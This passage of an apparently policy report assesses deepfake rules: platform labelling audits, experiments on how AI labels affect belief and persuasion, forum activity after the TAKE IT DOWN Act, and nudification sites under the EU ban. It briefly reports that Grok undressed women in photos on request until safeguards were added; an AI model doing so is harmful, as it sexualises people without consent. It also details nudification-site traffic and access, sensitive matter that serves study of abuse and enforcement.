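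Deepfakes found by searching for AI keywords had labels much more often. Someone who writes "madewithai" under a video is not hiding its origin, and may well have added the label too. The labelling system therefore works best for makers already open about using AI.

The table compares the four platforms. The rate for posts on risky subjects is based on the full collection, which includes ordinary posts with no AI content, so a low rate is not necessarily a failure.

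| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Posts on risky subjects with an AI label | Labels visible without opening the description | Must creators label realistic AI content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 19% | 60% | Yes, but only video and audio |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 11% | 100% | Yes |
| X | 7 of 17 | 1% | 100% | No |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 5% | 82% | Yes |

A high labelling rate can overstate how often viewers see the labels. Instagram labelled more of the test uploads than any other platform, but two-fifths of the AI labels in the full collection appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two taps to open. Few people scrolling through short videos are likely to do so.

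Even so, platforms have improved. Rijsbosch and colleagues review a June 2025 audit by AI Forensics, which found labels on about half of the AI content it identified on TikTok and on less than a quarter on Instagram. Creators had added most of those labels. In a follow-up that August, TikTok had labelled only 1% of the posts from the automated accounts in the sample. By late August 2026, creators had added only about 40% of the labels on TikTok and Instagram, and the platforms had added the rest. The audits used different methods, so the comparison is loose, but all four platforms now label some content automatically.

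In May 2026, YouTube also introduced an internal detection system that labels content without relying on marks. The proportion of labelled posts in the audit rose sharply for videos uploaded from July onwards. Such a system could catch AI-generated videos that have lost their watermark and metadata or never had them. It can also be wrong, and YouTube lets creators remove labels based on this system alone, though not those based on more reliable signals. This lets creators correct mistaken labels, but dishonest creators can also use it to remove accurate ones.

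### How the losses compound

Moderate losses at each stage add up, as the multiplication below shows. The rates are invented for illustration, but the last two are close to results from the September audit.

Take 1,000 deepfakes. If 80% come from tools that add a machine-readable mark, 800 start with one. If 75% of those marks remain until somebody uploads the file, 600 are left. If the platforms label 65% of these, 390 have a label, and if 80% of the labels are visible without opening a description, viewers can see a label on 312. No stage fails more than about a third of the time, yet more than two-thirds of the deepfakes reach viewers without a visible label:

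0.80 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.80 ≈ 0.31

Fixing one stage has a limited effect. If platforms labelled every file that still carried a mark, the total would rise from 312 to 480. Raising all four rates to 90% would bring it to 656. These figures support the EU's practice of putting duties on more than one party. They also give reason to doubt that better marking by AI companies would be enough without changes at the platforms.

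The multiplication leaves out two things. Some labels do not depend on marks, because uploaders declare their content or the platform's own system recognises it, and these labels would raise the total. The calculation also treats the losses as independent, as though every deepfake had the same chance of passing each stage. But as critics of labelling mandates argue, people who want to deceive avoid marks and labels on purpose. The losses fall most heavily on their posts, so the rate for the fakes that worry legislators most could be close to zero even if the average is respectable.

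The comedian's video should be more likely than average to be labelled if he makes it with Gemini and posts the original file himself. In September's test, all four platforms labelled such a file within 24 hours, though people who watched before the label appeared would have missed it. A fan who screen-records the clip, crops it and posts it to another platform without the comedian's name would remove the metadata and perhaps the watermark. If the new platform's software does not recognise the copy, viewers there would see a finance minister singing an apology, with no label.

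## What labels do to belief, sharing and persuasion

Even if the comedian's video kept its label on every platform, the label would help only if it changed what viewers think or do. Researchers have tested this mostly with survey experiments, in which they show many people a post or an article, label it for a random subset, and compare the two groups' answers.

A process label, such as "AI-generated", tells viewers how content was made. A harm label warns that content may mislead them, whatever tool produced it. The visible labels that the EU, China, India and South Korea require are process labels.

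Process labels and harm labels can have opposite effects on how well informed people are. A fact-checker puts a harm label on a post because it is misleading, so viewers who then believe it less are better informed. A process label goes on accurate and inaccurate content alike, so viewers who read it as a warning will also doubt accurate content. Others may read it as a technical note and share a fake anyway.

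### Labels on misleading images

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and others saw it with a small banner below the image. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated distraction task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

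Every label reduced belief. In the October experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27. A fall of 0.14 would move an average viewer from the 50th percentile of the unlabelled group to about the 44th, and a fall of 0.27 to about the 39th. In December, a banner stating both that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34, but neither message strengthened the other's effect.

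The "AI-generated" label did not measurably change people's willingness to share, like or comment on the post in either experiment. The labels that did not mention AI all reduced sharing and liking in October, but their effects were smaller in December and many could have been due to chance. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that changing beliefs without reducing engagement may be what a process label should achieve. That would suit the comedian, whose fans could enjoy and share the song while knowing that the minister never sang it. It is less reassuring for invented war footage, because people would doubt it a little more but share it just as readily.

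More detailed labels do not seem to change how much people engage with AI images. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) reports an experiment in which 105 participants saw basic, moderate and very detailed labels on such images. They considered the detailed labels more transparent but engaged with the images just as much.

The difference between process and harm wording may also depend on the audience. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested both wordings on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025 for *Implied Authenticity Effect*. On a scale from 0 to 1, "AI-generated" lowered the perceived authenticity of AI images by 0.091 and "misleading" lowered it by 0.093. They suggest that people treat any label as a general signal to be careful. However, the small print under "misleading" also mentioned AI, so the German labels were more alike than most of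 the American ones.

### Doubt about things that are true

Because Wittenberg and colleagues showed only misleading images, they could not tell whether labels made people more discerning or just more suspicious. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed 4,976 people in the United States and Britain a mix of true and false news headlines, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. An AI label lowered ratings by about the same amount whether the headline was true or false, and it lowered them even when a human had written the headline.

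The AI label had a small effect in the first of the two studies, lowering ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for a label reading "false". The AI label mainly reduced perceived accuracy. For correctly labelled AI headlines, the drop in willingness to share was not statistically significant in either study.

Altay and Gilardi ran a second study to find the reason. Some participants read that "AI-generated" meant AI had only polished a journalist's article, others that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, and others that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. Another group read no definition. The label lowered ratings only in the last two groups. People seem to assume that AI did everything when the label isn't explained.

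This finding supports the EU code's use of separate icons for fully generated and modified content. But Altay and Gilardi explained each definition to participants, asked them what it meant, and then repeated it. People who scroll past an icon will probably learn much less about what it means.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested images in the same way. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people, half of them in the EU and half in the United States. Half the posts made true claims, split evenly between ordinary photographs and AI images. The other half made false claims with either kind of image. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

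Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims illustrated by AI images when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. However, people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. Overall, the groups with labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. On a standard measure of this ability, where zero means guessing, they scored 0.41 and the group without labels scored 0.47, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

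The participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for deciding whether the claim was true. About three-quarters of those who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms. Yet 67% of the people whose labels were all correct thought they had noticed unlabelled AI images.

The Debrief's report *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes a study in which AI labels made misinformation more credible and reduced trust in correct scientific information. Most other experiments do not find that labels make the labelled falsehoods more believable, so this result needs replication before anyone bases policy on it.

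### Arguments written by AI

A fake photograph persuades because viewers take it as a record of something that happened, and a label gives them a reason not to. A label has less effect on how persuasive an argument is, because readers can weigh its reasons whoever wrote it.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether such labels make messages less persuasive in an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Participants rated their support for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, read a message in favour written by GPT-4o, and rated their support again. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author.

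The messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. Of the people told that the author was an AI, 94.6% believed it, but their support rose by almost the same amount as that of people told nothing about the author. The estimated difference was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval -1.73 to 1.96). Even at the bottom of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

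The test was mild in some respects. Few people had firm views on the policies, the messages were factual, and the label called the AI an expert, which may have made it seem more credible. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for AI messages that imitate a human voice or tell personal stories.

Earlier results were mixed. The survey article *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when told that an AI had written them. In another experiment it cites, disclosure hardly mattered because the messages were tailored to each reader's personality. Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure, since people can rate an AI's argument as unconvincing and still change their minds after reading it.

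Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found the same difference between how people judge a text and whether it persuades them. Their sample of 3,861 British adults is the best among these experiments because the survey company drew it at random from postal addresses, while most of the others used people who had signed up to online panels. Participants read an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC news page. For half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it.

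The notice lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.096 on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for basic income or on worry about misinformation in general. The last result is evidence against the common fear that labels will make people distrust everything online.

Wang and colleagues also gave half the sample a short explanation of generative AI before they read the article. The notice lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points less in this group than in the rest of the sample. The survey ran in mid-2024, when about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI. If unfamiliarity caused much of the distrust, labels may have a weaker effect now that far more people use these systems. The same caution applies to the results of Wittenberg and colleagues, whose participants answered in 2023.

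### Viewers who know that a video is fake

Most labels are easy to miss. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, avoided this problem by showing an explicit warning before the video. In two of their three experiments, participants watched what looked like secretly filmed footage of a local official, John Carter, admitting he had taken a bribe. In the third, a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Both people were fictional, and the researchers made the deepfakes themselves so that nobody could have seen them before.

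In the second and third experiments, 87% and 88% of viewers who saw the deepfake without a warning judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason. Among viewers warned that this particular video was a deepfake, 47% and 56% did so. The first experiment had no unwarned group, and 53% of viewers given this warning did so. When background noise hid the confession, only 10% to 12% judged Carter guilty and cited the video.

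The warning therefore had a considerable effect, but about half the viewers still relied on a video they had been told was fake. Some of them may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked only at people who accepted that the video was a deepfake. Between 45% and 54% of those people still used it to judge guilt.

Participants were judging a fictional man in a fictional story, and the fake confession was almost the only information they had. They may have treated it as part of the plot, much as filmgoers consider a character guilty although they know an actor is playing him. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule out this more innocent explanation. The groups were also small, as 34 to 75 people saw each deepfake that came with a warning.

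According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, fact-checks made participants less likely to believe deepfakes of real politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The negative feelings had largely faded after a week, which suggests that a single exposure does limited lasting damage. The feelings might last longer in someone who sees several clips a day.

Discrediting the person in the video does not seem to make a deepfake warning more effective. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports this result from an experiment in which a deepfake witness accused someone else of a crime.

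Incorrect warnings also cause mistakes. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, 90% of people who saw the real footage of the confession without a warning judged Carter guilty because of it, compared with 66% of those who were falsely told it was a deepfake. The same mistake would help a politician who was filmed doing something wrong.

### The implied-authenticity effect

Labels can also change how people see unlabelled posts. Viewers who learn that a platform labels AI content may conclude that an unlabelled picture is real, which is known as the implied-authenticity effect. Researchers had already found a similar effect with fact-checks, where marking some false stories made people more inclined to believe unmarked ones.

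Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their German experiment to test whether labelling some AI images makes unlabelled images seem more authentic. Each participant saw twelve posts imitating Instagram, six with real news photographs and six with AI images. In the groups with labels, three of the six AI images had one. Seeing labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. A label lowered the perceived authenticity of the image it was on by about five times as much.

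Much of that gain may be harmless. The rise was 0.024 for real photographs, and people who trust real news photographs a little more are better informed. It was 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which the experiment was too small to distinguish from zero. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for unlabelled headlines in either of their studies. The evidence of harm is stronger for labels' effect on other kinds of fakes, because Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs.

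A worked example shows when the effect could leave viewers worse off. Put the German results on a 100-point scale, so that a labelled false post loses 9.1 points of perceived authenticity and an unlabelled one gains 1.9. The total change over all the false posts a viewer sees is then

change = 1.9 × (unlabelled false posts) − 9.1 × (labelled false posts)

A negative result means viewers believe the false posts less overall than they would without labels, and a positive result means they believe them more. The one-third in the table is roughly the share of deepfakes that carried a platform's label in September's audit.

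| False posts in the feed | Labelled | Unlabelled | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 AI fakes, a third labelled | 33 | 67 | −173 |
| 100 AI fakes, a tenth labelled | 10 | 90 | +80 |
| 100 AI fakes, a third labelled, and 100 real photographs with false captions | 33 | 167 | +17 |

The gain and the loss cancel out when there are about 4.8 unlabelled false posts for each labelled one, so labels must reach about 17% of all false posts. A platform that labels a third of its AI fakes easily exceeds that share if they are the only falsehoods on it. It falls just short if it has as many real photographs with misleading captions as AI fakes, because AI labels don't cover those photographs.

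The calculation treats every false post as equally harmful. In the first row, viewers would still be worse off if, for the same rise in belief, each unlabelled fake did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a labelled one. That is plausible, because the people who bother to remove marks are those who most want to deceive. Without the mark, their fake would also avoid the loss of 9.1 points and gain 1.9.

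These figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.6 to 3.1 points, so the break-even share could be anywhere from 6% to 25%. Using only the smaller estimate for AI images gives a share of about 11%. If there is no effect, as with the headlines, partial labelling cannot do this kind of damage. The German participants saw labels on half of the AI images, and might have drawn weaker conclusions from a missing label if labels had been rarer.

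Platforms could reduce the effect by explaining that an unlabelled post may still be AI-generated. They could also mark authentic photographs, as YouTube does for videos when metadata confirms that a camera recorded them. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested another approach, in which creators disclosed which parts of an image AI had changed and why. The fifteen viewers used the information and noticed partial edits more often, but they did not consistently trust content whose disclosures they liked.

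### What the experiments do not measure

All the experiments described here took place in surveys or controlled studies. None used a platform's records of what people did after seeing a label, and none compared behaviour in China before and after labels became compulsory there in September 2025. They therefore cannot show whether a national mandate has changed what people believe or share. Wittenberg and colleagues call for field studies for this reason.

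Labels could have weaker or stronger effects in real feeds. Some of Wittenberg's participants admitted that they at first missed the banner on a single post, and people scrolling through hundreds would miss more. Earlier research on warnings also suggests that repetition weakens them. But Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies reporting that engagement can decline for labelled content, which would be a larger effect on behaviour than surveys of sharing intentions found.

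Belief and sharing intentions are also only steps towards harm. We cannot tell from a drop of 0.14 standard deviations in belief how many people would have voted differently, panicked or sent money. The clearest case is the retired father, who could lose his savings because of what he believes for ten minutes while someone is crying on the telephone. None of these experiments puts anyone under that kind of pressure.

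Belief is the wrong measure of the harm to the classmate, because no label would undo her humiliation. None of these experiments used intimate images, and it would be hard to justify one that did. In the closest evidence, viewers still held a fake confession against people they knew had not made it. If the same is true of intimate images, some students who know her picture is fake will still think differently of her.

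## Whether bans reduce the harm they target

A label cannot undo the humiliation of someone shown in a sexual deepfake, so supporters of bans have to show that bans make such images rarer. Sexual deepfakes made or shared without consent are the best test of this because legislators have banned them more clearly than any other kind, and researchers can count the forum posts that share them and the visits to sites that make them.

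When a site closes, its users may move elsewhere, so researchers have to check the places they might have gone before counting the closure as a success.

### Forum activity after a law and a closure

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examines two events in the spring of 2025. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had already indicated he would sign. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sharing sexual deepfakes, shut down. Its operators blamed a critical service provider that had cut them off permanently. The provider may have reacted to the bill, but nobody has confirmed this.

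Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted weekly activity on three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025, withholding the names of two to avoid sending visitors there. Website A has 2.7 million registered users and a section for fakes, which allows only images of adults who meet a test of fame. Website B is an image board where uploaders choose their own tags, such as "AI-generated" and "Fakes". The third, 4chan, is anonymous and has a section for adult requests. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from that section, 86.1% asked for a sexual fake of someone. Posters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

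Forums grow and shrink for many reasons, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. The researchers instead used a synthetic control, a comparison group that estimates what would have happened without the event. They built it from sections of the same site for other kinds of pornography, which the event should not have affected. They averaged these sections, weighting them to match the section for fakes as closely as possible before the event. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect.

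Suppose a section for fakes received 1,000 posts a week, closely tracking the average of two other sections that received 1,500 and 500. If those two sections later receive 1,600 and 600, the expected number for the fakes section is 1,100. If it actually receives 1,300, the estimated effect is 200 extra posts a week.

To check whether such a gap could be chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if the event had targeted it. They then ranked all 27 sections by how much the gap had grown. The probability that the section for fakes would rank first by chance is 1 in 27, or 3.7%.

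| Forum and measure | Average weekly gap after the events | Rank in the chance test | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, posts of fakes | +737 | 1st of 27 | 3.7% |
| Website A, newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 3.7% |
| Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 | 2.0% |
| Website B, newly active "AI-generated" contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 1.8% |
| Website B, posts tagged "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 53.5% |
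| Website B, posts tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 | 16.7% |
| 4chan, posts in the requests section | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 10.0% |

Activity stayed at or above the expected level everywhere except under "Celebrities", where the fall could easily be due to chance. Some increases were large: the gap between actual and expected activity was about half of the section's average weekly posts over the period on Website A, and about a third on 4chan. The 4chan result is statistically weaker than its size suggests because the test ranked only ten sections, so the lowest probability it could give was 10%.

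Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure moved activity between sites without reducing it. Migration from MrDeepfakes probably does not explain the whole rise. That site averaged roughly 130 posts a week (about 49,000 over seven years), and Website A alone gained more than five times as many per week. MrDeepfakes was probably busier in its last year than on average, so the comparison is crude, but it suggests that the trade was also growing.

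### What the forum study cannot settle

The two events were only a week apart, so the method cannot separate their effects. The Act might have deterred some people while the closure of MrDeepfakes pushed others onto the three forums, and the numbers would show only the net result.

The timing also casts doubt on whether the American law caused the rise. On Website A, the rise began in mid-March, more than a month before the House vote. A British deadline for platforms to assess the risk of illegal content fell on 16 March, and when the researchers moved the start date back to that day, the gap was about the same size. Users may have anticipated the American law, or something else may have started the increase. 4chan's figures are also harder to interpret because the site was offline from 14 to 25 April.

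The comparison sections contain mostly ordinary pornography, so they would not reflect a boom that affected only AI images. If better image generators were drawing people to the sections for fakes throughout 2025, those sections would have outgrown the rest whatever Congress did. This possibility weakens the claim that the two events caused the increase. It also means that the boom could have masked a deterrent effect.

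The figures for Website B need particular care because its "AI-generated" tag can cover invented people. There was no significant change in the "Fakes" tag, which is for images altered to look like someone else. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro accept that uploaders may also have switched from one tag to another.

Most importantly, the researchers measured the effect of announcing a ban, before anyone had done much to enforce it. The criminal offences took effect three weeks after the House vote, but platforms did not have to remove reported images until May 2026, eight months after the data end. The researchers saw no sign that any of the three forums was taking images down. Website A offers no way to request removal and seems to operate from Belize. 4chan accepts requests, but its posts disappear within days, often before a request could take effect.

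Earlier crackdowns provide some evidence that bans displace activity to other sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research on two 2018 American laws against sex trafficking. Two large sex advertising sites closed within weeks, but within months advertising on offshore sites had risen significantly, and the researchers detected no effect on violence against women. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. Other studies, however, found that some of Reddit's bans reduced activity and abuse on Reddit itself.

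### Nudification sites on the first day of the EU ban

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not ban nudification tools, so there was little reason to expect it to reduce their use, and it apparently did not. Indicator (2025) counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One of them, Clothoff, had nearly 2 million visits, more than twice its monthly average before the Act.

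ISD used a wider definition that includes face-swapping and photo-editing sites without safeguards. The 181 sites it identified in March 2026 had over 40 million unique visitors a month combined, and the most popular had 9 million. ISD believes the true number of tools is considerably larger because it searched only the public web.

The EU's ban is the first of these laws to target the tools themselves across a large market. On 2 December 2026, the day it took effect, Indicator and Agora Digitale Transformation tried from Germany and Italy to open the ten most-visited nudification sites. Nine still worked, as Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. Blocking all EU visits would have left them about five-sixths of their traffic.

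The auditors also uploaded a test picture to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content. Eight began undressing the person without requiring payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. The main safeguard seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent, which falls far short of the EU's requirement that providers be able to demonstrate consent.

The auditors had generated the picture with AI to avoid undressing a real person. The ban protects identifiable people, so a site did not break it merely by processing this picture. In principle, a site might refuse a photograph it recognised as a real person's, though the auditors saw no sign that any site checks. Inspectors will face the same difficulty when they gather evidence. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either obtain full access to how the sites process uploads or run protected tests with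 real photographs that volunteers donate.

One day is too soon to judge the law's effect, so the audit is best treated as a baseline for later measurements. But operators had known since the summer that the ban was coming, and only one of the ten appeared to have closed. That site was subject to Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification' but apps still online* (2026), so an EU regulator could presumably have acted against it easily.

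Enforcement had barely begun. Austria had not named an authority to enforce the ban, according to a press release from Grüne (2026), the country's Green party. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP who has been a target of deepfakes, said that "a ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras". Green MEPs had campaigned for the ban and commissioned the analysis that NewsIreland.EU describes, but Indicator published the same count of nine sites.

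A company's own ban can achieve little, as advertising on Meta shows. Meta had promised to act against ads for nudification apps, yet ISD found over 600 identical ones aimed at British users of Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025. Indicator counted more than 25,000 on Meta's services that year, including at least 9,156 for 11 tools since 10 September. In December 2026, the auditors still found ads on Meta for the platform behind one of the ten sites.

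Stopping the advertisements would probably not reduce the traffic much by itself. ISD traced 161 million visits to the ten most popular sites in its study over three months. Display advertising of all kinds accounted for 2.7% of them, social media for 3.6%, links from other websites for 16% and search engines for 25%. More than half of the visits came from people who went directly to the site. Some of those people may first have heard of it through an advertisement, so these shares may understate advertising's contribution.

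### What enforcement has changed

The clearest improvement followed pressure on a single large company. xAI limited Grok's image editing to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added safeguards against undressing people on 14 January. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts between November and the start of April that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most came around the turn of the year, and the number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, by which time Grok seemed to have stopped complying.

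Some of the fall in requests may reflect fading publicity, but the chatbot's refusal protects the woman in the photograph however many people ask. The safeguards did not affect existing pictures, and in late March ISD could still find sexualised images on X that Grok had made in December.

Apple and Google have a more mixed record. Nudification apps disappeared from ISD's searches of their stores between March and June 2026, but in July San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple remove eight such apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). In October, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reported that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 apps that could undress people. The accounts could download dozens of them, with or without parental controls.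 Apps that the companies later removed from their stores kept working on the test phones.

The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads in total, so the list must include popular general image and video apps. A company loses little by removing an app that advertises undressing. Removing a widely used photo editor that can also be used for undressing is harder, and a rule about safeguards inside the app would probably achieve more.

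San Francisco had already sued makers of undressing tools, bringing a case against 16 websites in 2024, according to TechSpot. The suit may have affected those sites, but two years later the city attorney was still pursuing the same trade and had turned to the companies that distribute the tools.

Prosecutors have also closed sites that host the images. The seizure of CFAKE in June 2026 was the first under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which lets the government confiscate property used to commit the offence, including web addresses. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos depicting 14,000 people on the site, which had 4 million views a month. Italian police had alerted the American authorities, and French police arrested a suspected administrator in Nice. A ban in one country would have achieved much less without help from the other two.

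In September, prosecutors in New York seized twelve more domains, whose operators had sold sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, according to the Manhattan District Attorney's Office's *Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026). The office said it would watch for the sites' return under other names. It would not say whether arrests or charges would follow, according to Greig's *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (2026). The next month, the FBI and French authorities seized two sites that carried deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, and arrested a 25-year-old suspected administrator, according to Johnson's *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites* (2026).

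These numbers are substantial for a trade with few large sites. Researchers from Lancaster University and Dartmouth College examined 400 web addresses in February and March 2026 and found 88 that hosted AI-generated sexual images made without consent, including 38 devoted to such images, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). Even if all 14 domains from the CFAKE and Manhattan cases had been among those 38, 24 would remain.

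A seizure can help victims even if the uploaders go elsewhere, because the old links stop working and a new site has to build an audience. Shultz and colleagues found eight members of the European Parliament in images still online and 26 in leftover search results from domains that authorities had seized. Those results can still embarrass someone, but a dead link is far less harmful than a live video. The forum study could not detect this benefit because it counted posts, not views.

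| Action | What changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| A provider cuts off MrDeepfakes, May 2025 | The site closed | Activity on three other forums stayed level or rose |
| xAI restricts Grok, January 2026 | Grok apparently stopped undressing people on request | Earlier images stayed on X |
| Apple and Google act on apps, spring 2026 | The apps disappeared from ISD's searches | Test accounts could reach 135 apps in October |
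| American authorities seize CFAKE, June 2026 | The site went offline, and French police made an arrest | Google still listed its pages months later |
| Manhattan prosecutors seize 12 domains, September 2026 | The sites went offline | Prosecutors had announced no charges, and the operators could return |
| The EU bans nudification systems, December 2026 | One of ten leading sites closed | Nine worked on the first day |

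Britain's age checks for pornography offer a partial analogy. Since July 2025, sites and apps that carry pornography have had to verify that users are adults, and visits to the sites that complied fell. Enforcement can therefore change what large, visible companies do, but people did not necessarily watch less pornography, since they could switch to sites that ignored the rule or hide their location. The administrators of Website B said they would comply, but also encouraged users to get software that hides their location. Of the 163 nudification sites that ISD could reach from Britain in April 2026, only two verified ages. Another 61 asked visitors to click a button saying they were adults, and 100 did not ask at all.

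### The chance of being caught

A ban deters people to the extent that they expect to lose more by breaking it than they gain. In the simplest model, the expected loss is the probability of being caught multiplied by the penalty:

expected loss = p × penalty

Research on crime generally finds that raising the chance of being caught deters people more than raising the penalty. Mantzarlis (2025) estimated in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that the nudification trade may earn up to $36 million a year. A small company with a turnover of 1 million euros, which the EU can fine at most 70,000 euros, might make a profit of 600,000 euros. If regulators fined it the maximum once in twenty years on average, its expected loss would be 3,500 euros a year. Even if they did so every year, it would keep 530,000 euros of its annual profit.

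Losing its website would hurt the company more, but only if it could not quickly return. Two weeks offline would cost it about 23,000 euros, while a permanent shutdown would cost it everything it expected to earn, so the Manhattan prosecutors' promise to watch for new domains may matter as much as the seizure.

The odds are even more favourable for people who post the images. Almost 11,000 people contributed to Website A's section for fakes during the forum study. If prosecutors caught ten of them and each received the TAKE IT DOWN Act's two-year maximum, the average contributor would face an expected sentence of less than one day. Few people make this calculation, but they can see that others post and nothing happens. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro infer that many users know about the law but are not deterred, although they did not ask any users. James Strahler received his fifteen-year sentence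 a year after their data end, and news of such sentences might make the threat of punishment seem more real.

Shultz and colleagues see the same weakness in countries that already have specific laws, such as Australia, France and Italy. They call these bans important because the laws mark the conduct as a serious crime, but ineffective because offenders are hard to identify and the tools and sites stay in place. They also suggest, based on early evidence, that some of the trade goes underground, where police would find offenders even harder to identify.

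The student who undressed the classmate's photograph is much easier to catch than an anonymous user of 4chan. Other pupils know who sent the picture, it is on their phones, and a school can start an inquiry the same day. A ban could therefore deter such a student far better, provided that teenagers have heard of the law and schools report offences. But a 13-year-old can easily get the tool, and Köver notes that such sites ask only for an email address before producing the first few pictures free. The forum data cannot show whether fewer pupils do this than before, because most of what happens in a school never reaches a public forum.

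Large companies such as xAI, Apple and Google are the least able to escape regulators' notice, and a scandal could damage their valuable businesses. Some companies act before anyone orders them to. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe how CivitAI, a site where people share AI image models, tightened its policies in April 2025 as the American bill advanced. This is why the best results so far have come from companies that make or distribute general tools, and the worst from anonymous operators.

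It also limits what the FTC's May 2026 warnings to nudification companies could achieve, because a company could satisfy the agency by adding a removal request form and keep selling the tool.

### Fraud and cloned voices

The evidence on voice fraud is thinner, partly because the harm is harder to count. An investigator can see that a forum post asks for a nude picture of a coworker, but someone who loses money to a caller like the one who phoned the retired father may never learn whether the voice was a clone, a recording or a good impression. A rise or fall in reported losses would therefore be weak evidence of AI's role, and weaker evidence of the effect of any particular rule.

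Under the simple model, a new ban on cloning voices for fraud would probably do little, because fraud law already covers it. If a fraudulent caller is very unlikely to be caught, another penalty barely changes his expected loss. Customer checks at voice-cloning companies would help more, because they raise the chance of catching him.

Regulators can often trace illegal robocalls from known businesses and campaigns, as the FCC traced the fake Biden calls. The FCC's fine should worry other political consultants, who have clients and reputations in the United States. But it is not evidence that scammers abroad have made fewer calls, and one case cannot show that campaigns have.

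### Comparing bans with labels directly

None of the researchers discussed so far has compared a ban with a labelling rule on the same harm. The label experiments measure what people believe or say they would share, while the studies of bans count posts, visits and closed sites. A fall of 0.14 standard deviations in belief therefore cannot be compared directly with a rise of 737 posts a week.

A direct comparison would need similar places, some with a ban and others with a disclosure mandate, and a harm that both rules could plausibly reduce. American states might allow such a comparison for political deepfakes, and researchers could build a synthetic control from states that passed neither rule. The comparison would be much less useful for sexual images because labels do not address the injury, so weak results for a ban would be a reason to enforce it better rather than to try labels.

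The effects of bans and labels will be hard to compare in the EU, because its ban on nudification systems took effect on the same day as the marking duty for AI systems already on the market. If fewer fakes circulate in 2027, researchers will have trouble telling how much each rule contributed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had the same difficulty separating the effects of the House vote and the closure of MrDeepfakes, which happened close together.

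## What each kind of rule costs lawful users

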